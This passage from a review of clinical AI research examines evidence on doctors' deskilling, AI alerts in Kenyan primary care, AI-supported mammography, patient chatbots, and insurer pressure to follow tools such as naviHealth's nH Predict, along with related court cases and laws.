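The two studies also counted different growths, because the Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. Doctors there may therefore have been missing mainly small adenomas, which the Norwegian trial would not have counted, although advanced ones were too rare to be sure. Missing only small adenomas would probably do patients less harm. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy, and Digital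 Pathology*, many of the extra growths found with AI are tiny adenomas, and no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths.

The Polish and Norwegian results overlap statistically. An odds ratio of 0.8, or a fall of about four percentage points, lies inside both confidence intervals for experienced doctors. The fall in the Polish study is unlikely to be pure chance, but the study cannot show that AI caused it. The Norwegian trial makes it unlikely that a loss as large as the Polish one lasts long once experienced doctors stop using AI. It did not test them during the period when they were using it.

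Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers. He has received consultancy and speaking fees from Olympus, which made the AI system in the Polish study. If anything, those fees would have given him a reason to hope for a better result than the one he helped publish.

### Three years at a Japanese centre

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for much longer. A Japanese centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and from 2021 to 2023 the researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI with 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked detection with a running total of results, which makes gradual improvement or decline easier to see.

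When working without AI, doctors who had detection rates of at least 25% before the study improved over the three years, and the others stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over that long anyway, which could hide some harm from AI. Still, any harm was too small to cancel out the improvement.

A response to the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), cites other figures from it. Doctors working without AI found more of the larger adenomas and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of doctors working with AI. The response suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, a steady adenoma detection rate could be falsely reassuring, because doctors would be finding more harmless growths and fewer dangerous ones.

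This would be a serious problem with AI assistance, but not deskilling, because the doctors did better at finding cancer when the AI was off. The explanation is also uncertain. Invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small polyps, so a twofold difference may mean that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI. The response argues that the differences are too consistent to be chance and describes the groups as well matched, but matching can miss unrecorded differences.

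### Doctors who learn with AI from the start

Researchers have to study never-skilling differently, because a trainee has no earlier performance to compare with. They have to follow one group that learns with AI and another that learns without it, then test both groups without AI.

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six doctors at a Polish centre. Three trained with AI and three without, and each had to do at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then looked at each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%.

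This is the opposite of never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues think trainees learned to inspect the bowel more carefully because of the AI's frequent alerts, including false ones. The AI-trained doctors did spend about a minute longer on the inspection, although times were missing for 38% of patients.

Six doctors are too few to settle the question. The confidence interval for the difference, 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, looks narrow because it reflects 6,000 patients, but the main uncertainty is how good the six doctors would have been regardless of AI. In an earlier study that Orzeszko and colleagues cite, trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. With so much variation, two groups of three could easily differ by five points even if AI had no effect. The researchers also used past records rather than assigning trainees to AI at random, and the trainees may have had different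 mentors.

*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a small experiment in which 12 trainees, randomly assigned to groups, learned a standard system for grading ultrasound images. Afterwards, those who studied alone scored 38 on average, those who had computer assistance scored 52, and those who had an expert teacher scored 54. The computer was a good teaching aid, but a short course cannot show how years of using AI on the job affect a doctor's skill.

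People who warn of never-skilling mostly worry about reasoning. Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore and his colleagues describe three ways never-skilling could happen, according to Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*. Students may miss the practice that Nguyen describes, may not learn when to trust the AI, or may fail to notice their own uncertainty.

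Experienced doctors could face a similar problem. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience may know little about a particular kind of case. A cardiologist with 20 years of experience who asks an LLM about a rare muscle disease is a beginner at diagnosing it, and she may remain one if the LLM always supplies the diagnosis.

These arguments are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them. Laurah Turner, who oversees AI in education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, told Cottingham that researchers have not yet made the matched comparisons needed and have only "sparks of signal". *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* reports an Austrian survey in which 80% of 438 students had used AI for their studies or assignments, but warns that such figures are not direct evidence of impaired reasoning. Sánchez searched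 for studies of both detection and diagnostic reasoning in July and August 2026, but cites only the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence that doctors lose skill. His review does not include the Norwegian trial.

Colonoscopy may be a poor guide to how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The AI takes over only part of the work, since the doctor still has to steer the camera, clean the bowel wall, look behind its folds and decide whether a marked spot is a polyp. An LLM can take over almost all of a diagnosis, from the list of possible diseases to the choice of tests, and a trainee who copies its answer practises very little. On the other hand, watching a screen for something that rarely appears is tedious, so people may be especially quick to relax when AI is also checking it. A doctor who enjoys working through difficult cases might keep doing so even with an LLM available.

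Doctors also learn about their mistakes differently in the two tasks. When an AI system marks a spot on the bowel wall, the doctor can look at it immediately, and a laboratory can later confirm whether it was an adenoma. A wrong diagnosis may take weeks to discover, and by then the trainee who accepted it from an LLM may have moved to another ward.

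## What happens to doctors' decisions in real clinics

Some doctors already consult LLMs about patients most days. Between March and June 2026, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 German doctors training in general practice (*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, 2026). Eight used AI daily and seven used it several times a week. Fourteen used it for ideas, mostly about possible diagnoses in unclear cases, and nine used it to check a view they had already formed. They also used it to look up drugs and doses and to draft certificates and reports. They mainly used free apps on their own devices, and seven worked in practices that had no AI tools.

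The researchers contacted 48 trainees, and these 17 volunteered. Their answers show how some doctors see their own habits, but not how common AI use is among doctors in general. Fourteen said that the decision stayed with them, and one explained, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Three admitted to a case in which an AI answer had strongly influenced them, or nearly had. Several thought general practitioners were especially at risk, because they often have no senior colleague nearby to ask.

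When a doctor asks AI a question on a private phone, the patient's record doesn't show it, so researchers have mostly studied tools that clinics or hospitals provide. The results differ from those of the written-case experiments in two ways. First, in the one trial that examined individual warnings closely, clinicians rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. Second, AI affected decisions in ways that an experiment with one doctor and one written case leaves out, such as by removing a second doctor's opinion or advising the patient before the appointment.

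### Warnings that clinicians ignored

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the medical record as the clinician fills it in. A green tick means the tool found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert appears on top of the record, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

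The AI tool comes in after the clinician has written down her findings or plan, and it interrupts only when something looks seriously wrong. Michigan Public (2026) describes the case of Njeri, a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited the tool. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri listened to the heart and made the referral herself, so the tool improved her judgement without displacing it.

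Many warnings had no such effect. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. Penda had randomly chosen about half of the clinicians to receive the tool. For the other half, the AI ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have shown. They counted the visits "left in red", in which the last AI check of some part of the record was still red. At first, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts were hardly more likely to fix the problem than those who did not.

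Penda's managers had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so they set out to change how clinicians responded. They showed each clinician how her left-in-red rate compared with her colleagues'. Respected colleagues gave weekly coaching, and engineers made the tool faster. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Penda made these changes at around the same time, so the study cannot show which mattered most.

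Clinicians had practical reasons for ignoring a warning. Some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Early versions of the tool asked for tests that the clinics could not do. If an alert arrived after a clinician had explained the plan, she had to go through the awkwardness of taking back what she had just told the patient, which physicians reading written cases never have to do.

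Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated a sample of the visits. After the coaching began, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI. In the month before, treatment errors were only 4% lower, which could have been chance. However, the raters judged only the written records, so a tool that prompts fuller notes can make care look better than it was. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and its employees helped to analyse it.

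Clinicians could also learn to write whatever turns the light green to improve their scores, but the colour did partly reflect the quality of care. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits that ended with a red light for diagnosis and in 21% of those that ended with a green one. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. They seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the AI pointed them out, although the study did not test them with the tool switched off.

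### Better notes, similar outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the tool made patients healthier. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

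Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

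The comparison may also understate the benefit, because some of the clinicians assigned to work without AI may already have learned from the tool. The trial began four days after the end of the earlier study, in which about half of Penda's clinicians had used it.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and how clinicians responded to them. They rated 92% of the alerts as mostly or fully safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

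Clinicians must have rejected some or all of the AI's advice in at least 521 of the 716 unjustified choices, because they fully followed only 195 alerts. Unlike the Lahore trial, this one had no planted errors. When only one alert in 25 is unsafe, clinicians have far more opportunities to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice.

The reviewers worked from records, so they may have judged the clinicians too harshly. A clinical officer might skip a recommended test because the patient cannot pay for it or is visibly improving, without recording why. But unrecorded reasons are unlikely to explain most of the 521 cases. If the reviewers are even roughly right, Penda's patients had more to gain from clinicians taking the AI's warnings more seriously than from clinicians being more cautious about the AI.

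### Warnings that helped patients

AI warnings can save lives when physicians heed them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI advice to clinicians, most of it given during live care. Only one was a randomised trial with deaths as its main outcome. In that trial, physicians received an AI system's reading of patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Fewer patients died when physicians got the readings, and the benefit was concentrated among patients whom the AI had classed as high-risk. One would expect this pattern if the warnings were responsible, since a physician has little reason to change the care of a patient with a reassuring result.

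An earlier ECG trial shows more clearly that an AI warning can lead to a diagnosis. The AI checked for signs of a weakly pumping heart, which is easy to miss because some patients have few symptoms. The trial covered 22,641 adults at 45 US primary care sites. Doctors who received the AI's result newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% for doctors who did not. Among patients with a positive AI result, the figures were 19.5% and 14.5%.

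In this trial, the AI alerted doctors to a possible condition that they might not have considered, and a heart scan could then confirm it or rule it out. A warning like this is less likely to displace judgement than a recommended treatment is, because the doctor gets an independent check before acting. The main downside of a false alarm is an unnecessary scan.

Who receives the warning also matters. In a study of 19 US hospitals, an AI system calculated every hour how likely each ward patient was to deteriorate, and nurses working remotely reviewed the scores. After an alert, patients at hospitals using the system were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals that had not yet introduced it. The hospitals did not adopt the system at random, so other improvements may account for part of the difference. Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit seems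 to depend as much on how a hospital routes and acts on alerts as on the AI's accuracy.

### One radiologist in place of two

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial, which included about 106,000 women, tested whether AI could make most of the second readings unnecessary. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

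*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) presents the final results. Interval cancers are cancers found between screenings, often because the earlier screening missed them.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
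| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Mammogram readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no more false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could have been due to chance. Sánchez gives a confidence interval from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, which met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse than reading by two radiologists.

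The MASAI trial removed the second radiologist's independent reading for most mammograms. Two radiologists who read the same image separately can catch each other's oversights, and when they disagree, someone has to look again. In the trial, the AI's score determined which women got a second reading. The trial therefore handed the AI the decision about how carefully to examine each woman's images, but left the diagnosis to radiologists, at least one of whom still read every mammogram.

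The AI also influenced the remaining radiologist's judgement. The MASAI researchers say they showed radiologists the risk information "to introduce a beneficial bias", in a passage quoted by Applied Radiology's *MASAI Trial Demonstrates AI-Assisted Mammography Screening Increases Cancer Detection, Decreases Radiologist Workload*. A low score should make a radiologist less inclined to call a woman back because of a faint shadow, and a high score should make the radiologist search harder. The researchers were thus trying to improve decisions through the same influence that had misled radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

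The results suggest that this worked on average, but some radiologists may still have dismissed a real cancer because the score was low. Most of those cases would turn up later as interval cancers, and the AI group did not have more interval cancers overall. The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme, and nobody recorded what each radiologist would have decided without the score, so the results cannot show how often the AI changed a decision or made one worse.

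The benefit to patients is also smaller than the detection figures suggest. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or might never have caused harm. Patients can benefit greatly from finding the first kind two years earlier, but not from treatment of the second. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it cannot show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

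### Clinical notes that look the same

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a trial of a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without first seeing a general practitioner. While patients waited, PreA asked about their symptoms and history for about three and a half minutes. It then wrote the specialist a report with one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests and treatments.

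The 2,069 patients saw 111 specialists. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.4 minutes when they had not used it. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. One might expect automation bias in these conditions, since the doctors were in a hurry and saw the AI's diagnosis before they met the patient.

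Tao and colleagues checked doctors' notes for signs that the doctors had simply adopted the output of the chatbot, PreA. They took 576 notes on patients who had used PreA and 300 on patients who had not, and trained a computer program on two-thirds of them to tell the two kinds apart. On the remaining third, the program did no better than chance. The number of diagnoses, tests and treatments per patient was also similar with and without PreA. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's output.

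The test would probably have detected changes that affected many notes in the same way, such as doctors copying the chatbot's phrases, writing longer histories or ordering an extra scan for every patient. But copying was unlikely because the researchers had the specialists read the reports on patients' phones to prevent them from pasting text into the notes.

The test could not detect a doctor who accepted the AI's diagnosis and wrote it down in her own words. Suppose PreA swaps the diagnoses of two patients, one with asthma and one with heart failure. If the doctor follows it both times, both diagnoses are wrong, but the hospital still has one ordinary note about each disease, so the wording and the number of diagnoses haven't changed. Detecting this kind of deference would require comparing decisions about the same patient.

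Tao and colleagues compared the PreA chatbot's reports with doctors' notes on the same patients. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the doctor had not recorded a diagnosis. When doctors did record one, it matched PreA's more than 90% of the time. This does not prove that doctors deferred to the chatbot, since both may have been right about common illnesses. The researchers also counted a match with any of PreA's accepted alternatives as agreement.

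With a small change, the trial could have better tested whether doctors deferred to PreA. It could have had PreA interview the comparison patients too, without showing its reports to their doctors. If those doctors agreed with the reports just as often, the high agreement would mostly reflect shared knowledge. If they agreed much less often, the reports were probably changing diagnoses. As run, the trial shows that PreA saved time and had no obvious effect on the notes, but it does not show whether doctors kept their own judgement.

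### Advice that reaches the doctor through the patient

Patients may bring AI advice to doctors who never use AI tools themselves. About 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports a preregistered experiment that tested what happens when patients do this just before an appointment.

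The experiment ran for a month in mid-2025 at a large public hospital in China's Sichuan province. When patients booked online with any of 117 doctors, the hospital sent a random half of the patients a link to a medical chatbot. The doctors did not know about the experiment. It covered 11,666 completed visits, and patients who were sent a link used the chatbot before 17% of their visits.

Patients rarely brought up medicines or tests themselves, but the chatbot mentioned each in almost 60% of its replies. It added a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but when it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time.

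The doctors' decisions changed in the same direction. Of all these visits, 87% ended with a prescription and 23% included a diagnostic test. The table shows how much the chatbot changed outcomes like these, in percentage points.

| Outcome of the visit | Effect of sending the link | Estimated effect of using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine prescribed | −2.2 | −13 |
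| Antibiotic prescribed | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

The first column compares everyone who received a link with everyone who did not. Only 17.1% of those who received a link used the chatbot, so Chen and colleagues in effect divide by that share to estimate the effect on users (4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 27). This is valid if the link made no difference to people who ignored it. The estimate applies only to the kind of patients who used the chatbot, who were more likely to be young, male and employed. The drop in return visits was only marginally significant.

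A fall of 27 points in prescribing is very large for a tool that the doctors did not use. It may be partly because doctors at this hospital prescribed so much to begin with. The effect on traditional medicine and antibiotics was larger among doctors who had prescribed more of them than their colleagues before the experiment. Doctors who said they welcomed health knowledge that patients had found themselves also changed their decisions much more than those who believed patients should strictly follow instructions.

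Whether the chatbot displaced the doctors' judgement depends on what happened in the consultation. A patient might say that she would rather avoid antibiotics, and the doctor might agree that her sore throat will clear up without them. He has learned what she wants and taken it into account. Another doctor might believe that the antibiotic is necessary but give way because consultations at this hospital last about nine minutes and he has no time to argue. In both cases, the hospital's records would show that no antibiotic was prescribed.

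Chen and colleagues think doctors more likely ordered extra tests to accommodate patients' requests than to protect themselves from complaints by patients who seemed better informed. Their reason is that testing rose among doctors who were open to patients' views but not among those who stressed their own authority. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the two explanations directly.

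The doctors do not seem to have changed their general views about treatment. Their patients without the chatbot received the same care as patients of 62 other doctors whose patients had no access to it. The effect on the doctors' prescribing and testing also disappeared once the experiment ended. However, only about one in twelve of their online bookings involved a patient who had used the chatbot. Doctors might change their habits if most of their patients arrived with similar advice.

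It is also unclear whether patients were better off, and Chen and colleagues do not try to settle the question. Doctors in China are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, and total spending did not change. But some patients may have gone without a medicine they needed.

The researchers argue that the chatbot's leanings came more from its developers' choices than from medical evidence. A developer may face legal trouble if its chatbot recommends a harmful drug, but patients and hospitals pay for an unnecessary test. The researchers gave the patients' opening messages to six widely used LLMs. All of them recommended tests without reservation at least 92% of the time, but the figure for medicines ranged from 10% to 56%. If the models were only passing on medical evidence, their rates for medicines would probably be closer together.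 However, some of the variation may come from how the models phrase their answers, and it is often sensible to advise a stranger to have a test before taking a drug.

Patients offered the chatbot in the experiment were also less likely to say they would follow their doctor's advice completely. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% said they intended to, compared with about 90% of the others. But they bought prescribed medicines and completed tests about as often as the other patients. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, so the differences it found are less reliable than those in the hospital's records. Of the chatbot users who answered, 81% said they had told their doctor about it. Doctors who weren't told may have mistaken the chatbot's advice for the patient's own opinion.

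## When insurers, courts and regulators shape how far doctors follow AI

A doctor who is free to reject an AI's advice may still have to write a justification, explain herself to a manager or accept a worse performance score each time she does. The experiments described so far leave out this pressure, because physicians who overrode the AI in them faced no such consequences. The best-documented cases come from US health insurance, where the clinicians under pressure work for the insurer and review the care that other clinicians give.

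### How a cost changes a decision

Suppose a physician puts the probability that the AI is wrong at p, and that following a wrong recommendation would harm the patient as much as overriding a right one. If she faces no penalty for disagreeing, she should override whenever p is above 50%. Now suppose she also weighs a personal penalty for overriding, c, measured as a fraction of that harm. Overriding then seems worthwhile only if p − (1 − p) > c, or p > (1 + c) ÷ 2. If c is 0.4, she has to be more than 70% sure that the AI is wrong.

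A physician who is 60% sure the AI is wrong will therefore still follow it. She has reached her own view of the case, but the AI's output determines the decision. Warning her about automation bias would not help, because the AI never persuaded her.

Pressure to follow AI can also improve decisions. Penda Health's clinicians made fewer errors after managers began to track how often they ignored the AI's mostly sound warnings. Pressure from an insurer is more problematic, because the insurer saves money whenever its staff follow a prediction that a patient will need only a short stay.

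For *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven German hospital doctors who had used an AI system for choosing antibiotics. Most did not expect to lose clinical autonomy, but one thought health insurers would probably push for "listening to AI".

### naviHealth's predicted discharge dates

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Many patients are too weak to go home when they leave hospital, so they spend some weeks in a nursing facility. A company called naviHealth manages this care for insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought it in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over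 documents in AI coverage denial case*.

The company's tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million earlier patients. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated its use in 2023, in articles reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. They describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, for whom the tool predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for about three more weeks of care.

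UnitedHealth says that physicians make every denial. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, and 122 medical directors, who are physicians. Coordinators can approve more care but cannot refuse it. If they are unsure whether a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to a medical director, who applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The company acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help set when they review each patient, so even by its own account, the prediction influences when someone considers whether payment should stop.

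Ross and Herman obtained internal documents that describe stronger pressure. In 2022, naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%. The target applied to each coordinator's patients as a group, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for 101 days in total.

One coordinator had 27 patients. If the tool had predicted 17 days for each, the total would have been 459 days, and the 1% target would have allowed fewer than five extra days across all 27. Recovery times vary far more than that. If the predictions were right on average but individual stays typically differed from them by eight days either way, the total would vary by about 42 days (8 × √27), or 9%, by chance alone. The coordinator would then miss the target almost half the time, even if every patient went home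 on exactly the right day.

A naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the 1% figure came from company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care. Over thousands of patients, 1% is a reasonable check of the predictions' accuracy. But managers who hold one employee to it mostly punish her for bad luck, and she can protect herself only by getting patients discharged sooner.

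Former employees said it felt this way. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing her goals, which included the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines. Other staff complained in internal messages that physicians had overruled their recommendations to keep patients who still needed IV antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one of these physicians "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

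The documents are good evidence that the targets existed. They don't show how many patients lost care they should have had, and the former employees who spoke to reporters may have been unusually unhappy. UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not give staff incentives to use a tool to deny care.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. These decisions were mostly about whether to admit patients to a facility, whereas the coordinators' targets were about how long patients stayed. UnitedHealth says its medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to refuse admissions. The rise is consistent with an insurer trying to cut this kind of care, but it doesn't show that the tool caused the refusals.

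### What the courts have decided

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that the company used a tool called nH Predict in place of physicians and made employees follow it under threat of dismissal. They also allege that patients who appeal a denial win more than 90% of the time, and say this proves the company knew the tool was inaccurate. UnitedHealth denies this and says the figure seems to cover the whole Medicare Advantage market. Even if the figure is correct, it is not the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

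The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's insurance documents had promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about care, and the court can examine whether the company kept that promise without judging whether each patient needed more rehabilitation. This is a narrow basis for protecting professional judgement, since an insurer that had promised its members less might have faced no claim.

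In March 2026, the same court's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and on whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce performance and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care, but it does not have to hand over the source code. The order does not decide whether the families' allegations are true.

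That was still the position in autumn 2026. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the main allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class, so the families cannot yet sue on behalf of other members. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. She later told both sides to propose extensions at a hearing recorded in the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), so any trial may start later than planned.

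### Cigna's batches of denials

The insurer Cigna faced a different accusation, that its doctors signed denials without looking at the cases. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx, which checked the tests and procedures on each claim against a list of those Cigna would pay for with the patient's diagnosis. Claims that did not match went in batches to a company doctor to reject. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total.

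If the figure of 1.2 seconds is right, the doctors could not have read the patients' files, so they formed no judgement for the software to overrule. Their signatures only made it look as if they had. Cigna disputed the reporting, saying that PxDx was simple sorting software and not AI, that it dealt mainly with low-cost tests, and that patients had received the care before the review.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed. The judge assessed whether the claims were legally adequate, not whether they were true.

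### Which choice a jury would forgive

Treating physicians also risk malpractice lawsuits. Some legal scholars expected this risk to discourage them from following AI, because courts tend to protect doctors who provide standard care, and AI may recommend something else.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested this in 2023 and 2024. Participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. Ella was harmed in every version. Participants imagined judging a lawsuit. The Americans and the German members of the public took the role of jurors, and the German physicians took the role of medical experts.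 Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

| What the physician did | Dose Ella received | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected standard advice | Non-standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
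| Accepted non-standard advice | Non-standard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected non-standard advice | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups were harsher on a physician who rejected standard advice than on one who accepted it. When the advice was non-standard, they rated accepting and rejecting it similarly. A physician who fears a lawsuit is therefore safest accepting standard advice, and has more freedom when the AI recommends something unusual.

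In both middle rows, Ella received the non-standard dose. American participants rated it 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, and German physicians 0.76 points more. German members of the public rated it about the same in both cases. An AI recommendation can thus protect a physician who departs from standard care, contrary to what the legal scholars feared.

Tacconelli and colleagues used a lenient test to conclude that ratings for accepting and rejecting non-standard advice were equivalent. It allowed a difference of half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points among the Americans, which is more than the 0.71 points that a physician lost by rejecting standard advice. For Americans, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.1 points in favour of rejecting to 0.36 in favour of accepting. For German physicians, it ran from 0.12 in favour of rejecting to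 0.67 in favour of accepting, so they may well prefer a colleague who accepts non-standard advice from the AI.

Every average was above the middle of the scale, so even the physician who rejected standard advice seemed fairly reasonable to most people. A real jury would hear from experts and argue about the verdict. The study also used a single cancer case and did not vary whether the physician had a good reason to disagree. People might have judged a physician who rejected the standard dose because Ella's kidneys were failing as much more reasonable than one who gave no reason.

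The incentive to accept AI advice that agrees with standard care may be healthy in many cases, since a physician who rejects such advice is going against both the AI and standard care. The incentive does harm when she has noticed something that neither accounts for.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, bars AI systems from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can do that, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers may still use AI in their reviews, but the AI must not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients or replace a clinician's decision.

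A doctor who signs a batch of denials unread would break this law, because it requires her to consider specific things as well as to make the decision. Its effect on a case like naviHealth's is less clear, because UnitedHealth says physicians already make all its denials, and the law does not mention performance targets. The law probably does not apply to Medicare Advantage, for the same reason that the Minnesota court dismissed most of the families' claims.

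Arizona went a little further with a law that took effect in July 2026. It requires an insurer's medical director to personally review a denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A regulator could enforce the review requirement by checking records. Independent judgement is much harder to check, because the signature is the same whether the physician agreed with the software after careful thought or out of habit.

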